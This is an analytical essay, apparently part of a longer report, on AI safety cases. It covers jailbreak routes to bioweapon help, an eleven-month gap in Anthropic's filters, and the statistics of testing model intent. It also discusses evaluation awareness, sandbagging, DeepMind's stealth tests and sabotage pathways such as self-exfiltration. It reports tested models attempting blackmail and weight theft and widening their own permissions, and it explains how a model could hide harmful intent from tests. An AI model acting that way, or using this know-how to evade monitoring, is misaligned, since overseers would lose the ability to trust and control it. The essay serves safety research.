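| How the weapon-maker gets help | Why Anthropic thinks this less likely | What the judgement mostly depends on |
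|---|---|---|
| Finds an unpublished universal jailbreak himself | Extensive testing has found few, and most seem to make the model's answers worse | Capability |
| Obtains one from somebody else | The seller would have to keep it from Anthropic, and the buyer would risk being caught | Opportunity and intent |
| Abuses an exemption given to a trusted customer | Anthropic vets these customers and watches how they use the model | Opportunity |
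| Steals the weights | Most attackers would find this very hard | Capability |
| Uses a copy that another thief has released | The thief would have to spread it without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down | Capability and opportunity |
| Asks harmless-looking questions and pieces together the answers | The filters are designed to limit this | Capability |

Few of these reasons concern the weapon-maker's intent, which mostly enters the argument earlier, in the assumption that the weapon-maker is a patient amateur who needs help for months. thezvi objects that if the real danger is an expert stuck on one step, a single successful jailbreak might be enough, and Anthropic's priorities would be wrong. Anthropic conceded in February that it could not be confident about short interactions. It said its filters try to block those too, but that it would be less sure of its safeguards if short interactions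 turned out to help weapon-makers.

The argument that jailbreaks are rare also depends on how hard people have looked for them. thezvi infers from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. This suggests that a more skilled searcher can find jailbreaks that a hundred hackers a month have missed, and a determined weapon-maker might have that skill or hire someone who does.

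Anthropic also argues that a weapon-maker is unlikely to buy a secret jailbreak because several unlikely conditions would all have to hold: the jailbreak would have to exist, its few buyers would have to keep quiet, and one of them would have to be the weapon-maker. But these conditions are correlated, because a seller who wants to keep a jailbreak working has good reason to choose discreet buyers, and someone planning a biological attack would be discreet. The combined chance may still be small, but it is larger than the product of the separate chances.

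Anthropic also does not give likelihoods for the individual routes, so readers cannot add them up to assess a defence that would stop several kinds of attack.

### Eleven months without filters

While Anthropic was making this argument, contractors were using its models without the filters. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported in August that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

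A setting intended only for internal use had stopped the filters from blocking anything. It had also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, so nobody could have found the problem by reviewing flagged conversations.

Outside firms vetted the contractors. Anthropic wrote that many of these firms could not have screened out even the less capable kind of weapon-maker, and added in a footnote that such a person could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

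In February, Anthropic had described the customers allowed to use its models without filters. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Users of a government version needed American security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic had granted exemptions to named individuals instead of whole organisations. But it had not vetted the contractors, who outnumbered the life sciences company's possible exemptions by five to one.

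Anthropic later wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". So the report omitted misuse by contractors because Anthropic had not thought about it, not because Anthropic had judged it unlikely. Such an omission is easy to mistake for a considered exclusion. The report had a section on trusted users, and readers could reasonably have assumed that it covered everyone with unfiltered access.

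Anthropic already had a test that might have caught the problem. It regularly sent the same prompts to its own service and to versions of Claude hosted by Amazon and Google, to check that the filters blocked the same material on all three. Its February description of the test mentions no other places.

In a footnote, Anthropic had considered periods when the filters stopped working. It treated them as somewhat worse than periods when a universal jailbreak was available, and expected them to be rare. It had earlier predicted that effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, but the filters were off for the contractors every day for eleven months.

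After discovering the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms in those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing, which left 62. Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen safety-testing transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

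Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the length of a conversation is a poor guide to how much help someone received in total. In February, Anthropic had expected a weapon-maker to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which he could get from many short conversations. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, though most of that was surely ordinary work.

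The search is better evidence. If it would have caught any contractor seeking help with a weapon, finding none among 50,000 people suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 17,000 were doing so. That is reassuring about the contractors, but it would not justify removing the filters for the public, because at the same rate a product with ten million users could have nearly 600 people looking for such help. The search may also have missed someone who worded their questions carefully.

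Luck probably helped too, because someone who wanted a weapon would have had to know or discover that this job gave access to an unfiltered model.

Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from its original rating of very low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible". Since the review found no clear misuse, the higher rating must mostly reflect reduced confidence in the defences. The Next Web reports that the discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that it had missed other gaps of this kind. That is a sensible conclusion, and few safety cases allow for undiscovered gaps.

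A second failure involved the same group. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data, and thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

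These contractors were insiders who did not need to steal a model to use it. A security standard that focuses on the weights can exclude "sophisticated insiders" as too difficult to stop and still fail to stop much less sophisticated ones who only want access. The weapon-maker argument also leaves out the contractors' motive, since nothing suggests that they were trying to build a weapon.

### Who misused Claude in 2026

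Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes in detail cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which the company caught people misusing its models. The cases involved suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, spyware companies, state propaganda bodies and politically motivated individuals. Five of the case studies concern biology, and the people in them were working scientists.

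In one case the filters blocked a request to help write a grant application for research on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The research would have altered the virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, but it might also have led to better vaccines. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) reports that the application seemed to come from civilian researchers, but that the work would be done at a military research institute. Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) reports that the user then tried to get around the block.

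Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had military uses. Scripps News reports that Anthropic could not be certain whether the people involved meant harm.

These scientists differ from the amateur described in February, who needs months of guidance. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people rarely ask a model outright to build a biological weapon, and that the danger comes from small pieces of specialised help. Such help resembles the last route in the table above, which Anthropic had called unlikely.

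However, the cases do not show that the February argument was wrong. Anthropic looked for activity by state institutions, so it unsurprisingly found scientists who worked for them. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's warning that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. They would not include an amateur who asked a few clumsy questions and gave up, or anyone Anthropic failed to detect, so they cannot show how common each kind of misuser is.

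They do show that experts try to use these models for work that could be dangerous, and that even someone who knows the user's employer and has read the grant application may not be able to tell what he intends. If a safety case depends on separating harmless scientists from harmful ones, some of each will therefore be mistaken for the other. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by banning some accounts and restricting other suspicious ones to older, weaker models, which limits what a user can do without requiring Anthropic to determine his intentions.

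Anthropic has also admitted that one of its exclusions no longer holds. According to a passage quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic aimed its 2025 models' safeguards mostly at novices because those models were far too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It wrote that for today's models "we cannot make that same assurance".

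Anthropic had left experts out because it judged that the model wasn't capable enough to help them much. That judgement became wrong once Anthropic improved its models, whether or not anyone's intentions had changed. Its newer models, such as Claude Fable 5, now restrict a wide range of biological questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

The new restrictions also have a drawback. In February, Anthropic had not extended its filters to everything that might help someone create a novel weapon. It said the risk was low because its models had limited abilities, but it also worried that wider filters would hold back useful medical research, and it was unsure whether they would do more good than harm. A safety case should keep these two reasons separate, because better models undermine the claim that the risk is low but may strengthen the concern about research.

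The September report also describes someone who, without needing the weights or an insider, collected a model's output to reproduce its abilities in another model. Mint quotes Anthropic as calling this "an industrial-scale, covert campaign". The copy might have some of the original's dangerous abilities but none of its safeguards. None of the six published routes in the February list covers this method, although the withheld one might.

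### Estimating the chance of a state-sized attempt

Companies rarely quantify how likely an adversary is to attempt harm, but Anthropic did so in August for novel biological weapons. It considered well-resourced groups that might design a weapon much worse than Covid-19. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the chance that each group makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that a successful group's weapon is used, on purpose or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade.

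Multiplying the three probabilities gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The combined chance for ten such groups would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range that thezvi describes. Anthropic regards 1 in 50 as the high end.

The range is wide enough to change a decision. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the world economy about $13.8 trillion, according to an International Monetary Fund estimate that Anthropic cites. For an event of that size, the expected loss would be about $70 million a year at the bottom of the range and $28 billion a year at the top. If every order of magnitude in between is equally likely, the average chance is about 1 in 300 a decade and the expected loss is about $4.6 billion a year. A defence that removed 1% of the risk would then be worth up to $46 million a year. It would be worth up to ten times that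 if the weapon were ten times as damaging as Covid-19, as Anthropic expects it could be.

thezvi thinks the estimates are too low. In February, Anthropic cited credible evidence that secret biological weapons programmes already exist, which sits awkwardly with a 1% to 10% chance that a group makes an attempt. The two are not quite contradictory, because a programme might be making known weapons instead of trying to invent a worse one. But a group that already has laboratories, staff and a willingness to break treaties has taken most of the steps towards an attempt.

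A more basic problem is that the chance of an attempt depends on its chance of success. A government that expects to fail may not try, but it may change its mind if it thinks AI would help it succeed. If a better model doubled the chance of success, and this persuaded twice as many groups to try, the risk would quadruple. An analyst who held the chance of an attempt fixed would expect the risk only to double.

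## Testing the claim that a model will not attempt harm

A developer can run its own model thousands of times and count how often it attempts harm. No one can do this with a foreign government that might start a weapons programme, so intent should be easier to measure in models than in people. Measuring it is still difficult, because showing that attempts are rare enough takes a great many runs without one, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Researchers who sketched early safety cases about misaligned models tried to avoid relying on intent at all, with mixed success.

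### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a model attempts something harmful with chance *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no attempts in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3. A tester who sees no attempts in *n* runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

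In the earlier example of a second network barrier, the developer could leave the barrier out if agents tried to break out in fewer than 1 in 25,000 runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the developer can say only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a limit 25 times the break-even likelihood. To show that the rate is below 1 in 25,000, the developer would need 75,000 clean runs, or seven and a half months of testing at 10,000 runs a month.

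The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate is probably lower. But after 3,000 clean runs, a developer who started by treating every possible rate as equally likely would still have an average estimate of about 1 in 3,000, more than eight times the break-even rate.

Imperfect monitoring raises the number of clean runs needed, to 150,000 if the monitors notice only half of all attempts. Even if the monitors notice every attempt, a single one raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 119,000 runs with no second attempt. The developer should decide what counts as an attempt before testing starts, because reclassifying one ambiguous run as harmless would reduce the number of runs needed by more than 40,000.

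The test runs must also resemble the runs the developer wants to draw conclusions about. A model that never tries to break out while answering arithmetic questions may behave differently when the barrier blocks something it needs for its task.

### When every run uses the same model

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but every run uses the same model, so 3,000 runs provide less evidence than 3,000 independent trials would.

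Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is harmful and attempts a breakout in 1 run in 100, and a 99% chance that it never tries. The average rate is then 1 attempt in 10,000 runs, so before any testing, the developer should build the barrier.

If a harmful model behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, 3,000 runs would produce about 30 attempts, and the chance of seeing none would be less than one in a trillion. Even 500 runs without an attempt would be strong evidence that the model was harmless. But a harmful model might recognise a test of its intentions, behave well during it, and try to break out only in the developer's routine runs. If a harmful model has a 50% chance of doing this, a test with no attempts cuts the chance that the model is harmful from 1% to about 0.5%, and the average rate of attempts to about 1 in 20,000 runs, which is still above break-even.

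| Chance that a harmful model would hide in tests | Chance of an attempt per routine run, after a clean test | Should the developer build the barrier? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 1 in 100,000 | No |
| 0.4 | about 1 in 25,000 | Break-even |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |

Further runs of the same kind don't help. With a 0.5 chance of hiding, 75,000 clean runs leave the rate at 1 in 20,000, the same as 3,000 did. The decision therefore depends mainly on how likely the model is to behave differently under test, which a safety case leaves out if it reports only the number of clean runs.

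The decision to omit the barrier also depends on the starting estimate of a 1% chance that the model is harmful. To omit it, the developer has to believe there is less than about a 0.4% chance that the model is both harmful and able to hide this. If the starting estimate were 10%, the chance that a harmful model could hide would have to be below about 4%.

Hiding is difficult because the model has to recognise almost every test. Suppose a harmful model recognises nine tests in ten and attempts harm in about 1% of the rest. In 3,000 test runs, it would fail to recognise about 300 and make about three attempts, so the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The model could behave well whenever it was unsure whether it was being tested, but then it would also behave well in many routine runs and do less harm.

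Running 3,000 tests works only if the model's mistakes in recognising them are independent from one test to the next. If all the tests share a giveaway, a model that notices it will recognise every one. Testers would learn more from 30 test designs run 100 times each than from one design run 3,000 times.

### Whether models can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 746 records of chats and of agents at work, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether someone was likely to use the output or only score it. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

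The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test record would score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so later models may well do better.

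Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so the scores do not give the chance that a harmful model would hide that it is harmful. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but that assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

The models may also have been responding partly to writing style. Every model tested rated sessions produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like ordinary use, and which model produced a session explained 11% of the variation in scores. Models scored up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents at work in an earlier benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues, which did not correct for this effect.

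Models also sometimes raise the subject of evaluation unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming. They also cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report published with the model), where Anthropic reports that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. Researchers have also seen OpenAI's o3 start to reason about how it was being assessed after training aimed only at making it more capable, so a developer can produce evaluation awareness without intending to.

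Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Models that do not write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but it was not obvious from their behaviour that they were unaware of them.

The most direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour comes from experiments that alter models' internal activity. Several groups, including Anthropic, found patterns of activity associated with detecting a test. When they strengthened or suppressed these patterns, the models' behaviour on safety tests changed. So at least some models pass safety tests partly because they detect that they are being tested.

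A tester can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building the test from real conversations. OpenAI researchers proposed removing the last answer from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that this left traces of the model in the original conversation, even when they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend starting from conversations with models from the same family as the one being tested. A developer that has released a model or two has plenty of these, but an outside tester may have none.

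### When bad behaviour in a test is misleading

A model that recognises a test may behave worse rather than better. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when it reasoned that its environment was contrived. It tended to treat the test as a puzzle that called for unconventional methods, or as a simulation without real consequences. Few testers looking for bad intent would want to count actions taken for these reasons.

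Some apparent misbehaviour is incompetence. *SysAdmin* (2026) tested whether models working as computer administrators would seek more power than their tasks required. Gemini models had the highest rates, according to an AI judge. The researchers reviewed the results and attributed some of this behaviour to hallucination or lack of ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated a list of future tasks as permission to do them all, and started on the next one without being asked. But the researchers also saw models give themselves wider permissions and abandon their assigned work, which is harder to attribute to incompetence.

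A developer should be careful about discarding such results. Israeli analysts in 1973 also found an innocent explanation for each sign. The omission rule concerns attempts, whatever the reason for them. A model that mistakes a real computer network for a game can do as much damage as one that deliberately attempts harm. A confused attempt should therefore still count if the same confusion could arise in routine use.

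### Arguing from inability instead

Given these difficulties, it is tempting to avoid the question of intent. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, tried to do this for scheming, by which they mean a model covertly and strategically pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. They write the chance that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome as the product of three probabilities:

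- the chance that the model is able to scheme
- the chance that it will scheme, if it is able to
- the chance that it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes.

Intent appears only in the second of the three probabilities. A developer who can show that the other two are small can assume the worst about intent by setting the second to 1. If the first and third are each 1%, for example, the product is at most 1 in 10,000 whatever the model's intent. Balesni and colleagues use the formula to organise the argument, and warn that any actual figures would very likely be wrong.

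"Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming" proposes three main arguments a developer can make: that the model cannot scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming even if nobody tried to stop it, or that the safeguards around it would prevent the harm. The paper describes the science of alignment as "too nascent" to carry a safety case, so it allows evidence of good intent only as support. It also acknowledges that nobody had yet confidently met many of the assumptions behind the main arguments.

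Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, make a similar choice for cyberattacks by people, arguing from inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason why a model will not do something.

The template by Goemans and colleagues starts with a list of risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target. The developer picks the ones that demand the least skill, designs test tasks to represent them, and checks whether the model lets an attacker perform as well as someone at the next level of skill. For example, the developer might test whether a technical person with no security training could use the model to match a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model cannot help with the easiest attacks, it is unlikely to be dangerous under the other risk models.

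That last step is doubtful, because a model can be useless to a novice and still help an expert. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers in chemistry and biology found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for technically trained users but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. A developer who tested only novices would have missed the benefit to experts.

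The template also cannot cover attacks that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to watch for new kinds of attack after release, respond to them and revise the safety case. They point out that this is much harder if the developer has published the model's weights, since it cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

### DeepMind's tests for stealth and situational awareness

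An inability argument about a misaligned model needs a test of covert capability, meaning the model's ability to deliberately and secretly undermine the checks used to judge it. Google DeepMind published such tests in 2025, with a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing and using facts about its own circumstances.

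Five tests measured stealth and eleven measured situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model works in customer support and can finish faster by breaking the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks on it. To score well, the model has to work out when it can break the rules without being caught. In a typical situational awareness test, the model cannot complete its task until it notices that one of its own settings is blocking it.

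In 2026, a team of outside safety specialists spent about four person-months reviewing DeepMind's safety case (Barrett, Campos Zabala et al., 2026, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). They praised DeepMind for explaining its reasoning clearly and publishing its tests. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the particular skills tested, but only weak support for the claim that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

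Nine of the eleven awareness tests overlap because they all check whether the model notices a setting that it needs to change, so Barrett and colleagues count about three distinct tests instead of eleven. They found only two of the five stealth tests informative. A model might do badly because it gives up easily or uses its tools clumsily, even if it understands its circumstances well.

The reviewers also question whether severe harm requires much stealth, since an adversary with the right access might need to go unnoticed for only a few minutes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and nobody at either company was hiding anything. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for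 severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage is a good counterexample.

DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to cause harm. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy rather than evidence. Models work faster than employees and produce far more than anyone can check, and developers have a financial reason to check them less.

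Perhaps the most serious objection is that a model could fail the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a risk for any inability argument, but the risk is greatest in tests of covert capability, because a model good enough at deceiving its testers could also hide that skill from them. Barrett and colleagues complain that DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did nothing to rule it out.

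This objection seems right in principle, but how much it matters depends on the model. A model that fails at simple deceptions and writes out its reasoning in plain English is probably not carrying out a sophisticated deception of its testers. This becomes less reassuring as models improve. Barrett and colleagues add that situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are working to give models one of the abilities that the safety case relies on them lacking.

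They also note that industries with potentially catastrophic failures often have to show a failure rate of around one in a billion. They know of no way to show this by testing behaviour alone. By the rule of three, such a test would need three billion runs without a failure.

### What later models did to the argument

DeepMind's argument still held for the next generation of models. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Its scores were broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, though it did notably better on two awareness challenges and much worse on one stealth challenge. Google concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for concern.

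Each challenge allowed 50 attempts. If a model fails all 50, its true success rate could still be as high as 6% by the rule of three. That may be too high for a model that people will run millions of times, although many of the failures probably reflect a real lack of skill.

Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's own specialists accepted that users might occasionally encounter deceptive behaviour, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth and situational awareness. Their judgement therefore relied on the model's limited abilities rather than on evidence about its intent.

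This argument is legitimate and shows why inability is worth establishing. But it provides no fallback if a later model keeps the tendency and gains the skill. Google also found records in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was in an artificial environment. Google used automated checks and human readers to look for deliberate underperformance and found none.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a level of stealth and situational awareness at which, without further safeguards, the company could no longer rule out a model significantly undermining human control. Google may still accept the risk from such a model if the safeguards are good enough, or if Google judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. The second option is an argument from intent, which Balesni and colleagues had considered too immature to stand alone.

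The new policy is clearer in one respect, because Google previously had no explicit rule for accepting a model that reached this level. But it places the level in a lower tier, for significant rather than severe harm, and requires a full safety case only for the higher tier. Google could therefore decide that a model capable of undermining its overseers was unlikely to try, without writing a safety case that an outsider could review.

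### What internals and training records can add

Since behaviour in tests can mislead, developers also look for evidence that is harder for a model to control, such as its written reasoning. Google found 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning comprehensible and 99.85% informative about the answer that followed. A reader can often see why a model did something, which helps separate a confused attempt from a deliberate one, although comprehensible reasoning may still be incomplete.

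Evidence can also come from the activity inside the model. Researchers have trained simple detectors, called probes, to tell from this activity whether Meta's Llama 3.3 70B recognises a test. A developer could then rerun its tests with that recognition suppressed. If the model still behaved well, the developer could lower its estimate of the chance that the model is hiding a willingness to attempt harm. The developer could not do this by repeating the tests unchanged.

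Such a check can be useful even if it is unreliable. Suppose the developer in the barrier example puts the chance of hiding at 0.5 and has already seen a clean test. It then applies an internal check that flags 80% of harmful models that hide and 5% of harmless ones. If the check raises no flag, the chance of an attempt falls from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 94,000 per run, and the developer can leave the barrier out. If the check raises a flag, the model is still probably harmless, with about a 7% chance of being harmful. But the chance of an attempt is now about 1 in 1,300 per run, nearly 19 times the break-even level, so the developer should build the barrier.

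The 80% figure is the hardest to support. Measuring it requires models known to be harmful and hiding it, which researchers would probably have to create on purpose. A check that works on those models might miss one that became harmful in some other way. A model can also recognise a test without planning to exploit it, so a probe that detects recognition provides little evidence of such a plan. The developer usually has to do this work itself, because outside reviewers rarely have access to the internals of the leading commercial models.

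Training records can show how a model came to behave as it does, because any bad habit that reinforcement learning strengthened should appear somewhere in them. Google searched some of Gemini 3 Pro's training output, by hand and with automated tools, and found odd behaviour and possible evaluation awareness. It described this as early work that showed the method could be useful.

Balesni and colleagues suggest using these records more ambitiously, to learn which features of training have led to scheming. A developer could then argue that its own training had none of them. This evidence about intent would not depend on how the model behaved in a test. But it requires a collection of known schemers, and it would not cover a route to scheming that nobody had seen before.

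Developers can also spoil this evidence by training on it. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning looks suspicious, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and behave as before. Google says that, with minor exceptions, it did not base rewards on the content of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, partly to avoid this. Training on the results of probes or behavioural tests can spoil their evidence in the same way. Anthropic combines several of these methods in its alignment assessments, and it has to keep at least some of them out of training for the results to count as independent evidence.

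## How published risk reports argue that models will not sabotage their developers

Anthropic has argued in a series of reports since October 2025 that its models are unlikely to sabotage it. Sabotage here means using access inside an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions in ways that raise the risk of a later catastrophe. For example, a model might falsify the results of safety research so that the company later releases something dangerous. Anthropic at first relied mainly on limits to its models' capabilities, but now relies more on the claim that they would not attempt sabotage. Its rating of the risk has risen from "very low" to "low".

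### Three sketches from 2024

In 2024, Anthropic sketched three possible safety cases against sabotage, before any of its models required one. It imagined a developer that could not rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe or defeat the tests and monitoring meant to prevent one. Such a model might do subtly bad work across many tasks in a company, hide its abilities or aims until release, or corrupt the scores if the developer used it to score other models' tests.

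A developer normally tests a model to learn what it can do and tends to do, but a model that might sabotage its developer might also sabotage those tests.

One sketch tried to avoid the circularity by examining the model's internal activity. The developer would search this activity for patterns linked to deception or harmful plans, and would end any session in which the most worrying patterns appeared. If they appeared more than a handful of times, it would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. It would also alter the internal activity to convince the model that nobody was watching, then check whether the model did better on tests of dangerous abilities or took opportunities to do harm. To show that the patterns were reliable, the developer would try them on three models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It would never use the patterns in training, because a model might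 then learn to suppress them.

The experimental results in this sketch were imaginary and deliberately optimistic. Anthropic said none of the three sketches fully dealt with sabotage. When it assessed a real model a year later, it made no significant use of evidence from the model's internals.

### Why three separate arguments did not work

Sam Bowman, who led Anthropic's first report on sabotage, had expected to make three largely independent arguments. Evidence about capability would show that the model was not clever enough for catastrophic sabotage, evidence about alignment would show that it did not intend any, and evidence about control would show that Anthropic would notice and stop an attempt. If each argument independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand.

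Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that none of the three arguments was strong enough to stand alone. The capability argument had become dubious for simple kinds of sabotage, because an unmonitored model can already do "a lot of quite scary things". The control argument needed infrastructure that no leading developer had fully built, partly because of difficult trade-offs with privacy and response time.

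The alignment argument came closest. Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions. But he could not rule out that something unusual in one conversation would make a model act out of character, and that the same conversation would give it a chance to do damage. A company that runs a model many millions of times has to worry about behaviour far too rare to show up in testing.

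Bowman's team therefore started by listing ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The team made a few dozen small claims about the model and the company, then wrote a couple of pages on each way, explaining how those claims made the risk low. The work took about six months, most of it spent asking hundreds of people about who would see a given odd behaviour, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. The team also found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the ways on the list. Finding such problems is a good reason to write a report like this even if its conclusion turns out to be wrong.

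A drawback of this approach is that the arguments no longer back each other up. Anthropic (2025) warned that substantially weakening any one of its main supports could substantially increase the risk. Bowman describes the result as a first attempt at a safety case for misalignment. His team chose the weaker term "risk report" because in many related fields "safety case" implies a level of rigour, based on decades of statistics, that AI safety does not yet have.

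### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

In October 2025 Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of sabotage from Anthropic's models of that summer was very low but not negligible. They concentrated on Claude Opus 4 and made three main claims about it:

- It is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work on its own.
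- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, although it may act badly in rare, isolated situations.

Only the claim about goals concerns intent; the other two are about inability, and Anthropic had fairly direct evidence for them. In one test, Opus 4 had to do a harmless job while secretly completing a harmful one. When it wrote out its reasoning, it could not avoid mentioning the secret job. In another test, it had to do machine learning research badly without a weaker model noticing. Usually either the sabotage was obvious enough for the weaker model to catch or the research was adequate. Anthropic said it was not highly confident that it had drawn out the model's full ability, and that better prompting might have improved the results noticeably.

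To support the claim about goals, Anthropic used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of conversation between staff and the model. In extreme artificial situations, Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail people or steal its own weights, but it nearly always did so openly. Anthropic found the openness reassuring because, if the model had also been making subtle attempts, some should have been only moderately subtle, and testers would have caught a few of those. They caught none across dozens of test variants. The argument is good for a model whose skill at deception varies between attempts, as Opus 4's seemed to.

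### What a model would gain by feigning incompetence

Anthropic also considered whether Opus 4 might be faking its unreliability, and thought this very unlikely for three reasons. The company had trained the model hard to be reliable, so underperforming throughout that training would have been difficult. Earlier models had also been unreliable, so the shift from real to faked unreliability would have had to happen in a single step. Faking would also have little strategic benefit, because Anthropic gives an unreliable model less work and less access.

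The argument about strategic ends assumes that a misaligned model would care more about being widely used than about looking harmless. American aviation officials once relied on a similar theory of what hijackers wanted. By August 2026, Anthropic was describing the opposite incentive. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company warned a misaligned model might underperform on a test to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

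A model could have both incentives at once. It could do its ordinary work well to gain access, and do badly only on tests of dangerous abilities. So the 2025 argument is reasonable against a model that fakes incompetence at everything, but it does not cover one that fakes selectively. This gap weakened the claim that Opus 4 was unreliable only a little, since much of the evidence for that claim came from mistakes in ordinary coding. The gap mattered more for the tests of deception, but Anthropic had a separate argument for those. They included reading the model's reasoning, so Opus 4 would have had to decide to fake its results without writing down any sign of the decision.

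### Nine pathways, later eight

Anthropic examined nine pathways, each defined by a crucial early action rather than the final catastrophe:

1. doing slightly poor work throughout safety research
2. sabotaging particular safety projects
3. hiding weaknesses in code that would help future misaligned models
4. tampering with the training data of future models
5. leaking the developer's confidential information to harm it
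6. copying itself out of the company and operating on its own
7. running an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company
8. sabotaging research at other well-resourced AI developers
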